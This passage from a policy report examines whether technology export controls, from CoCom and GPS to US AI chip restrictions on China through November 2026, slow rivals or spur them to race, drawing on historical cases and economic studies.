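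Europe's Galileo had similar origins. The European Commission proposed it in February 1999, while the United States was still blurring the civilian GPS signal. European transport ministers released the main development money in March 2002, almost two years after the blurring ended and despite American objections. The ministers wanted a system under civilian control and orders for European industry, which a better GPS signal did not provide.

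Including a rival may not stop it from building its own system either. China joined Galileo as a paying partner in 2003 but began work on second-generation BeiDou in 2004. The duplication cost a great deal of public money, but it also helped civilians. Most phones now combine signals from several systems, so they find their position more reliably, especially between tall buildings.

### NASA and the Chinese space station

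Since April 2011, a clause in the US budget known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. China finished assembling its own space station, Tiangong, in 2022. People often say that China built it because the US had kept China out of the International Space Station.

China decided to build a space station before the Wolf Amendment, so the amendment did not prompt the decision. In September 1992, China adopted a three-step plan for human spaceflight that ended with a permanent station. It bought Russian spacecraft technology in the 1990s, put its first astronaut in orbit in 2003 and approved the station in September 2010, seven months before the amendment. Its small test station, Tiangong-1, flew in September 2011, far too soon after the amendment to be a response.

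China was also not among the fifteen countries that signed the International Space Station's governing agreement in 1998. That earlier exclusion may have strengthened the case for a Chinese station, but it too came after the 1992 plan. The amendment mainly hurt joint science. In 2013, for example, NASA officials barred Chinese astronomers from a conference on planets around other stars. Several American astronomers boycotted the meeting, and NASA then admitted it had read the law too broadly.

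### CoCom and Soviet computers

The best historical case for denying technology to rivals is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology for the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of goods to withhold, including computers, software, telecoms equipment and machine tools. No treaty bound them, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask the others for an exception. CoCom granted thousands of these a year in the 1970s, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025).

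In the 1980s Western experts generally put Soviet information technology five to ten years or more behind the West's, according to the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power.

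The leaks are better evidence than these estimates, because they show what the Soviet Union could do once it got machines its engineers had lacked. In the early 1980s Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway illegally sold it advanced milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard then made propellers so quiet that NATO struggled to track the submarines that used them. President Nixon's administration had earlier allowed a company to sell the Soviet Union American machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

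A defector's documents suggest the same about electronics as a whole. The Pentagon calculated from them that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If foreign technology could halve the gap, withholding it must have helped keep the gap open. However, the Pentagon wanted stricter controls, so it had reason to exaggerate the losses.

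The Soviet Union also spent heavily to get round the controls. In 1963 the KGB set up a directorate to acquire technology, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers working on this around the world. Spending on this scale suggests that the Soviet Union could not easily buy or make what it was stealing.

### What the Soviet Union did to itself

Sceptics reply that the Soviet economy would have failed at computing anyway. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reports that even studies designed to measure the effect of controls found no substantial evidence that the controls mattered much. The United States loosened its controls in 1969 and tightened them ten years later, but the computing gap did not close in between. In 1978 the Commerce Department refused fewer than 5 per cent of applications to export to the Soviet Union.

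Neither argument is decisive. Companies seldom apply for licences they expect the government to refuse, so a strict rule can still produce a low refusal rate. The Pentagon's figures suggest that the gap in microelectronics did narrow after the 1970s, even if the Soviet Union remained far behind in computing generally.

The history of Soviet computing is more persuasive. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) says the Soviet Union began close to the frontier. Its first stored-program computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's, when CoCom already existed. The country fell behind largely by choice. Its leaders saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, while American companies found a huge market in payrolls, accounts and records. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the related M-20 and M-220 models over about fifteen years, while IBM built more than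 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963.

Goodman thinks the Soviet armed forces could have had better computers earlier if they had pressed for them. The Soviet government also barred most of its experts from travelling, so they couldn't learn from foreign colleagues even when CoCom would not have stopped them. Users had to write most of their own software and repair their own hardware.

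Foreign machines did not solve these problems. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all competed for the same IBM computer. Factory managers had production quotas to meet, and a new machine could disrupt a month's output. In one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. Galeev and Sastry still conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes".

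Western Europe is a rough comparison. Britain and West Germany faced no such embargo, but Goodman reports that the American lead over everyone was overwhelming by the mid-1960s. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have fallen behind in making computers even with open trade. The embargo mattered more to Soviet users, such as factories, which usually had to make do with Soviet machines. A British bank could buy an American computer when British ones were inferior.

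### How the Soviet Union responded

Under CoCom, the Soviet Union mostly built an industry that copied foreign computers, whereas the racing claim implies that the controls should have driven it to build a stronger industry of its own. In 1967 Soviet leaders decided to base their next generation of computers on foreign models, and they chose the System/360, which IBM had been making since about 1965. Most of the copies, called Ryad, were not ready for public display until 1973. Western firms had moved on to better designs by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced the earlier ones.

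*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis based on American archives, connects this decision to a loosening of the embargo. Only months earlier, the United States had started to allow licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. In Cappiello's account, the chance to buy foreign technology led Soviet leaders to cut original research that they already thought too expensive, and left the country dependent on its enemies for new ideas. Partial access may therefore have held the Soviet Union back more than a complete embargo would have.

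A company that wants to sell a rival its second-best products has an obvious reason to like this idea, but one decision is weak evidence for it. Goodman instead attributes the copying to the great success of IBM's machines, the poor results of the Soviet attempt at a similar family, and the fact that East German engineers were already copying IBM's design. Soviet planners might well have made the same choice without the new licences.

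Despite CoCom's controls, the Soviet Union was a military equal of the United States, and the military competition mattered most. Soviet leaders protected the armed forces from shortages by giving them the best engineers and equipment, so the shortages fell mostly on the civil economy. The controls probably delayed Soviet military electronics by a few years, and by more where a weapon depended on one machine that only the West could make. They can't explain most of the gap in civilian computing. There is also little sign that they sped up the arms race, because its main causes, including the nuclear rivalry, already existed in 1949.

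The controls did slight harm to civilians in the West. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The 1988 article *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology* quoted Seymour Goodman, who led a National Research Council study and had often heard from European executives that manufacturers chose Japanese components over American ones to avoid the paperwork on resale. The satellite industry had the same complaint, and the ITAR-free satellite appeared a decade after the article.

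### When denial works and when it backfires

The table below adds the nuclear cases to those in this section.

| Control | Rival's earlier plans | Substitutes | Effect on the rival | Effect on civil use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on encryption, relaxed in 2000 | Strong ciphers already public | Hundreds of foreign products | Little | Weaker security abroad, then flaws everywhere until 2015 |
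| US satellites on the munitions list, 1999–2014 | European and Chinese space industries already growing | European satellites | China lost access to American satellites; effect on its missiles unknown | Lost US exports, some abandoned research |
| Blurred civilian GPS, until 2000 | BeiDou approved in 1994; Galileo proposed in 1999 | Correction signals | Perhaps more money for BeiDou | Poorer accuracy at first, more signals later |
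| US limit on NASA's work with China, since 2011 | Space station planned in 1992 | Chinese and Russian technology | No visible delay | Less joint science |
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Soviet computer work under way by 1948 | Theft, smuggling, copying | Probably a few years' delay in military electronics | Fewer good computers in the Soviet bloc, some lost Western sales |
| US atomic secrecy towards Britain, 1946–58 | Plutonium reactor approved in 1945 | Britain's own scientists | A costlier British bomb | Less shared reactor research |
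| US denial of uranium to the Soviet Union, from 1945 | Bomb research since 1942 | Ore in eastern Germany | Higher cost, some delay | Little |
| Supplier rules on nuclear exports, since the 1970s | Varied by country | Few, mostly smuggled | Helped to limit the number of nuclear powers | Reactors still on sale, with inspections |

None of these controls clearly created a national programme where no plan had existed. The ITAR-free satellite comes closest, but it was a new product from an established company and lasted about a decade. These cases therefore give little support to the popular version of the racing claim, in which exclusion gives a country an ambition it never had. They give more support to a weaker version, in which a control, or the fear of one, can help to keep an existing programme going and make it easier to fund. BeiDou and Galileo both suggest that better relations may not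 end such a programme once it has started.

Denial slowed rivals most when they needed a physical object and had few other places to get it. CoCom's members made nearly all the world's best machine tools and computers, so a Soviet buyer had to find a member willing to cheat. The encryption limits, however, covered software that a competent programmer in any country could write from published designs. *High-Performance Computing*, a study of the same problem after the Cold War, similarly argues that whether a government can control a technology depends on its nature, its availability on world markets and the organisations that use it. Parts of a single computer system can differ greatly in how easily a government can control them, as an AI system's chips and weights do.

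A rival's own abilities matter as much as the quality of the embargo. The Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology but could rarely improve on it. Lind and Mastanduno think China is far better at this, pointing to its success in solar panels, batteries and telecoms. They also think today's allies are less united than CoCom's members, because they trade much more with China and feel less threatened by it. For both reasons, denial would probably be less effective against China than it was against the Soviet Union.

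Controls backfired most clearly when they hit friendly countries. American rules on satellites and encryption applied to European customers who had no wish to help China or the Soviet Union. The rules gave these customers a reason to find other suppliers, and they had the money and skilled engineers to do so. Each purchase they made elsewhere helped fund a competitor's next product. CoCom reduced this problem by giving allies a say in the control lists, but its members still quarrelled whenever the United States tried to add goods with little military value. Lind and Mastanduno expect any list to grow in this way, because each crisis gives politicians a reason to add something and few want to be the one who removes it.

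Eight cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, partly because several occur together. The Soviet Union had a poor system for spreading new technology and also faced an unusually broad embargo, so nobody can say how it would have done with only one of those handicaps.

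## Statistical studies of secrecy, embargoes and broken research ties

Statistical studies can draw on more data than a handful of historical cases provides, because a single control can affect thousands of firms or scientists. If the control applies to some of them but not to similar ones, economists can compare how the two groups changed after it began and treat the difference as its effect. The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the control. This assumption is usually the weakest part of a study because governments pick their targets deliberately.

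### Secret patents

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 patent applications on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. While an order was in force, the inventor got no patent and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued orders throughout the war but cancelled most of them on a single day, 30 November 1945, so secrecy could last from a few months for an invention from mid-1945 to five years for one from 1940.

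Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. Gross compared secret patents with others from the same technical field and year, and checked whether later patents cited them. Among inventors who had no contract with the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. The gap came from patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded, which suggests that long secrecy prevented some follow-on work but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

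Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents were in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 there was no clear difference. The evidence is thin because it covers only one company, and another firm may have sold an equivalent product.

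Firms that received many orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead, but Gross thinks this would have been easier for large firms, which reacted less.

Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to the contractors' own patents, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. Similarly, approved laboratories in a closed AI project might be able to keep building on one another's results, while a small company outside the project would lose access to that information and the chance to sell its own work.

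The orders did keep inventions out of public view. New terms from secret patents began to spread through books and other patents only in 1945, when their use jumped. This evidence can't show what foreign spies knew. The study's main weakness is that the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so the earliest follow-on inventions are missing. Reviewers also chose the more important inventions for secrecy. A change in their standards would distort the comparison between 1940 and 1945, but Gross found little sign of one.

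### Scientists who lost their colleagues

The First World War split science into two camps in 1914, and a boycott by Allied scientists of those from Germany and its partners prolonged the split until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on such research from home. Those who had relied on foreign research became less productive and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. *Threats to scientific progress* (2018), a shorter account by Iaria and colleagues, also reports a steep fall in research that earned Nobel prize nominations.

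Iaria and colleagues found that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the best 1 per cent of research as among those who had relied on the best 3 per cent. A government that withholds only a few outstanding AI papers could therefore do disproportionate damage to other people's research. However, the war also took scientists away from their laboratories, and the comparison removes that effect only if the war disrupted both groups equally.

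American policy has caused a milder break in research ties since 2018. That year the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, also began to investigate scientists' undisclosed foreign ties.

*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 113,000 American scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere, especially on measures weighted by citations. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, adds that the United States and China both published less than the rest of the world in the most affected fields in 2019 and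 2020. In interviews, scientists described being reluctant to start or continue Chinese projects, and losing talented staff and access to laboratories. The data run to 2021, so some of the decline may be due to the pandemic, when China closed its borders.

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), summarises a study by Aghion and others which found that the research of Chinese scientists with former American partners also suffered after the China Initiative began. It also describes work by Flynn and others, who found that from 2016 Chinese scientists became less likely to cite American papers than British ones. Both results suggest that cutting ties slows a rival's science, which a defender of controls could count as a success. But much of the American loss was in medical research, which has little to do with military competition.

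### French cotton under the blockade

The best historical evidence that an embargo can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, which greatly reduced the French Empire's access to British cotton yarn. The wars blocked some trade routes more than others, so some regions were better protected from British competition for reasons unrelated to their own industry. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) found that these regions added more mechanised spinning capacity.

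After the war, regions that had gained spinning capacity kept more of the industry, and their industrial output per person stayed higher until the second half of the nineteenth century. In an earlier version of the paper, Juhász showed that in 1850 France and Belgium, both part of the Empire before 1815, still had larger cotton-spinning industries than continental countries that had lacked this protection.

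Protection worked because British spinners had a long head start and could undersell any beginner. French firms could get the machines, but they would have lost money while learning to use them well. The wars kept their main competitor, the British, out of a large home market, and by the time British competition returned, many French firms could survive it.

The study's main weakness is that it mostly compares regions with one another, so some of the growth in the protected regions may have come at the expense of the others. The comparison between countries in 1850 partly answers this concern, but it involves only a few countries. French customers also had to do without cheap British yarn in the meantime.

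Chinese chipmakers are in a similar position when an embargo keeps better American chips out of their home market. For the French result to carry over, they would also need chipmaking equipment. Ordinary workshops could build spinning machines, whereas only a few companies make the equipment for advanced chips, and the American controls cover it too. The protection would also have to last, but the US government let Nvidia back into the Chinese market when it approved sales of the company's H200 chips in December 2025.

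Even with machines and time, an industry can survive without catching up to the leaders. France gained a viable cotton industry, but the claim that controls fuel an arms race holds only if China makes advanced chips sooner than it would have if it had kept buying them. That could happen only if Chinese firms learned faster than the leaders improved.

Juhász is cautious about applying the result today. In a 2017 interview with the American Economic Association, Juhász said that such arguments work only for countries behind the technological frontier. According to the article, multinational companies can now move technology and people around the world much more easily. China's chipmakers are behind the frontier, so they meet Juhász's condition. The point about easier movement is weaker for chips than for most goods, because the controls exist to stop that movement.

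### What American suppliers lost

Most studies of modern controls use the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The department usually refuses licences for Chinese companies on the list.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which an American supplier had a customer added to the Entity List or one of two related lists. On average, the supplier's shares fell 2.5 per cent relative to what market movements would predict. That was a loss of $857 million per company, or about $130 billion for all 156 suppliers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent, compared with similar American exporters to China.

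The suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. They also ended more relationships with Chinese companies that were not on the lists, probably because they feared these customers would resell the goods. Meanwhile, the targeted companies found new suppliers in China and apparently bought more from existing suppliers in other countries. For instance, they bought chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands until the Dutch government restricted those exports too.

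The share prices are strong evidence of a cost to suppliers. The data on relationships are less informative because they count a new Chinese supplier as a replacement even if its chips are slower or less reliable than the American ones. The revenue and employment estimates also leave out 17 of the 156 suppliers, because investors reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first one. When Crosignani and colleagues included them, the results were similar but less precise.

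*Back & Forth 5*, a reply from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. The greater danger, it argues, is that foreign suppliers will fill the gap and help China reach the frontier, so allies need to adopt the same controls. The ASML example supports this argument.

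Lost sales could also weaken American technology by leaving companies less money for research, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital investment. SCCEI's *How Does “Decoupling” Affect Firm Performance and Innovation*, which summarises work by Han, Jiang and Mei, reports no detectable link between the separation of the two countries' technologies and the amount or quality of American firms' innovation. The costs could still grow as the controls spread. According to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper, the share of American exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

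### Chinese firms after the 2007 rule

The clearest evidence that controls spur innovation comes from a rule that predates the chip embargo. In 2006 the US government proposed restricting exports to China of 77 types of product with both civilian and military uses. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 and restricted the other 59 from June 2007.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products that Washington dropped. The first group's imports of the restricted goods fell by 89.5 per cent from the United States and by 55.4 per cent from the world. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the other group's, and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Most of this response came from private firms.

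The firms also patented more in other technologies, so they weren't simply copying what they could no longer buy. Granted patents increased too, which makes it less likely that the firms were just filing worthless applications. But their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent, so the extra research had not made up for the lost imports by 2013, when the data end.

Chinese companies that made the restricted products responded more narrowly. Their patents related to those products rose by 361 per cent, but only from roughly 0.02 to 0.09 per company per year. Liu and colleagues had to identify these suppliers from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, so some may have become suppliers because of it.

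Washington considered military value, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere when it chose the 18 products to drop, so the firms that imported them may have differed from other firms. When Liu and colleagues instead matched firms on their size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. A method that needed complete data for every year gave similar but much less certain estimates.

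The rule also applied to sales for military use in China, so it was narrower than an embargo on the most advanced chips. Firms may find it easier to invent around a missing component than around the main product they need.

### Chinese firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List disagree about whether targeted firms innovate more or less. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports that companies on China's stock markets applied for more patents and invested more in research after the United States added them to the list. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* also finds an increase in research, partly because of government subsidies, with a stronger effect at state-owned firms.

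Cao and colleagues found the opposite for patents. They matched firms on the Entity List with unlisted Chinese firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The listed firms' patents fell by 9.9 per cent, or 14 per cent when weighted by citations. The decline came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors, while other listed firms patented more than before. Firms with large stocks of patents were less affected.

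Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, measured effects on the whole business. After five years or less on the list, firms had on average 58 per cent less revenue and 33 per cent fewer employees than comparable firms, and the gap widened over time. Listing had no significant effect on profits or on solvency, the ability to pay debts.

These losses are large, but the sample is small and selective. It includes only 149 of the more than 1,200 Chinese firms on the list, and each had to have published accounts for at least three years after its listing. Leaving out firms that closed soon after they were listed could make the damage look smaller than it was. Listed firms may also have moved business to new companies not yet on the list, which Albertson and colleagues could not track. Such moves would make the damage look larger than it was.

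| Study | Control | Firms studied | Research or patents | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule | Importers of restricted products | Research spending up 49%, patents up 41% | Sales down 3% |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Entity List | Companies on Chinese stock markets, 2017–22 | Both up | Not reported |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Manufacturers on Chinese stock markets | Research intensity up 17% the next year | Not reported |
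| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Firms that patent regularly | Patents down 10% | Not reported |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 public and private firms, 2012–24 | Not measured directly | Revenue down 58% |

### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies use different measures. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it rises when sales fall faster than the research budget. A firm that lost 58 per cent of its revenue could halve its research spending and still report a 19 per cent higher intensity. A 17 per cent increase in intensity is therefore compatible with lower research spending. Liu and colleagues found higher total spending, which is better evidence of greater effort.

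The studies also differ in which patents they count. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, while Liu and colleagues also included utility models, a Chinese category for smaller improvements. A firm on the Entity List might also file fewer patents to avoid revealing its work, so the decline could partly reflect secrecy rather than less innovation.

The controls also differed. The 2007 rule restricted ordinary importers' access to certain products, but they could still trade with other American firms and work with American inventors. The Entity List names specific companies, which can scare off their partners and customers as well as their suppliers. This would explain why Cao and colleagues found the damage among firms with American collaborators. The companies listed on Chinese stock markets may have fared better because they could raise money from investors as well as receive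 subsidies.

The studies may disagree about state-owned firms because they cover different periods. By the time the United States greatly expanded the Entity List after 2018, the Chinese government was putting much more money into self-reliance, and state-owned firms were well placed to receive it. Liu and colleagues also had very few state-owned firms in their sample and could not measure those firms' response precisely, so their result does not rule out a strong response.

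The studies agree more closely on what happens along the supply chain. Like Liu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that patents rose in the technologies that listed firms had drawn on. Patents fell in the technologies that drew on the listed firms' work. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) report the same pattern, in which targeted firms and their customers suffer while the targeted firms' Chinese suppliers become more productive and more original. Overall, separation from American technology leads Chinese firms to patent more but earn less, because they have to reinvent things they used to buy.

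French cotton fits this pattern, since the blockade helped spinners but hurt anyone who wanted cheap yarn. A chip embargo should likewise help companies that make Chinese chips and chipmaking machines, and hurt companies such as DeepSeek that need chips to train models. It could slow Chinese AI for some years while strengthening the chip industry that might eventually end the shortage. These studies can't show how long that would take, because none isolates advanced AI chips.

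China's own export controls have had a similar effect on other countries. Albertson and colleagues describe a study by Alfaro and others, which found that after China limited rare earth exports in 2010, innovation and exports surged outside China in industries that use these minerals heavily. The customers innovated as well, perhaps because they could redesign their products or find other mines more easily than an AI company can replace its chips.

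### What comparisons between firms leave out

All of these comparisons cancel out anything that affects both groups equally. If the Chinese government answered chip controls by paying every electronics company to do more research, the unlisted firms would speed up along with the listed ones, and the estimate would miss the national response, which is the main subject of the racing claim. The comparisons could also overstate the country's gains if a government rescued targeted firms with money it would otherwise have given to their competitors.

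The Chinese studies are therefore good evidence for only part of the racing claim. They show that firms in a large economy can respond to a control, and the study of the 2007 rule suggests that some did more research than they otherwise would have. But the studies measure patents, research budgets and sales. Patents related to the restricted products come closest to military capability, since Washington chose those products for their military uses. None of the studies measures weapons programmes or how carefully companies test dangerous technology, so they can't show whether controls cause an arms race or make a rival more reckless.

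They do support Feith's argument that controls constrain Chinese companies, because a firm that loses more than half its revenue relative to its peers is under pressure even if it survives.

The evidence on secrecy and broken research ties bears more directly on the delay claim, but none of it measures the harm that secrecy prevented. Delaying a new plastic by a few years might have been worthwhile to keep radar designs from Germany, but a similar delay in a medical discovery could lead to many deaths without protecting anyone.

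## Chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

American controls on AI chips are the largest attempt so far to keep a rival from building advanced AI. The US government has tightened them and also loosened them several times, so the record shows how China reacted to both.

### How the rules changed

The first restrictions came during President Trump's first term, when the United States barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making chips for Huawei. From 2019 it also worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. The October 2022 rules extended the restrictions to the whole country. The table draws mainly on Feith's testimony and on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for its clients.

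| Date | American action | Effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools | They can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips |
| October 2023 | Changes the performance limits and adds technologies | More chips and tools need a licence |
| January 2025 | Issues the diffusion rule for the rest of the world | Buying through other countries would become harder |
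| April 2025 | Blocks the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet the earlier limits | They lose a chip well suited to running models |
| May 2025 | Stops enforcing the diffusion rule | Their foreign subsidiaries can apparently buy Blackwells, Nvidia's leading chips |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Legal purchases can resume |
| December 2025 | Allows the more powerful H200 | They can apply to buy chips far better than any China makes in quantity |
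| May 2026 | States that foreign subsidiaries need a licence | The subsidiaries' route closes |
| November 2026 | Restricts the use of American chips from a distance | They may lose much of the compute they rent abroad |

The gap in the controls that opened in May 2025 seems to have been an accident. The diffusion rule had incorporated older limits on Chinese firms abroad, so those limits apparently lapsed when the government stopped enforcing the rule. A subsidiary in Malaysia could then buy servers that its parent in China could not.

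The administration also shelved a 2025 Commerce Department rule that automatically extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. This was a concession to China, which had threatened to retaliate.

### Four ways to get compute

Chinese companies can buy American chips legally if the chips fall below the limits or the US government grants a licence. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the newer policy as conditional sales to approved customers, with revenue sharing, and warns that American companies could finance their competitors. But China had received no H200 chips by April 2026, four months after the policy changed. The American licence terms were fairly strict, and the Chinese government also seemed reluctant to let the chips in.

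Smugglers usually send servers through a third country. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. Feith cites an estimate that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The median, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

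Trade statistics also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the server first, so a server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures. The prices are suspicious, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. The firm sells the data behind this estimate, and the public statistics also include unrestricted servers.

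Renting is simpler, because a developer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia or Virginia without owning it. According to a South China Morning Post report cited by ServerNews, a Russian technology site, this rented capacity was equivalent to 1 million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies broke no American law by renting. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials began to map the practice after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

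Finally, Chinese companies can make their own chips. Without EUV machines, their factories have to print each fine layer in several passes on older equipment. This ruins more of the chips and makes the rest more expensive.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

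The rule requires anyone who exports or passes on advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. A licence is also needed if the compute is for companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is enough for many businesses but far too little to train a frontier model. Linked sites count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between them. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

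Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

Overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). This will be hard to enforce if a customer hides behind a subsidiary or an intermediary. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that officials can't effectively track AI chips at scale. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

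The market reacted quickly all the same. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. Some customers with no connection to China will probably have to wait for servers too.

### How far behind is China?

The gap is widest in chip production. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures Feith uses, estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, while Huawei will produce 62,000 to 160,000. American output would be 43 to 111 times as large.

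The gap in compute that companies can use is much smaller. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, uses a ratio of about six to one between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms. A year's production isn't directly comparable to a stock built up over several years, but the contrast suggests that Chinese firms still depend mostly on foreign chips. The controls have therefore been much more effective at holding back Chinese chipmaking than at keeping American chips from Chinese developers.

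China's chip output looks larger when analysts don't adjust for quality. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, so those 750,000 would equal about 94,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's in computing power. That is within the Institute for Progress's range, so the two sides' figures are compatible.

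Chinese chips are improving, but so are Nvidia's. Feith cites a forecast that the gap in power could reach 17 times by 2027. In September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the new chip will still trail Nvidia's best when it goes on sale in 2027.

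The gap between the two countries' AI models is much narrower. Chan put it at several months or more. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models in August, though far behind in semiconductors. In his newsletter piece *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) put the American lead before November's restrictions at three to six months and the lead after them at nine. It is too early to have measured the nine-month figure.

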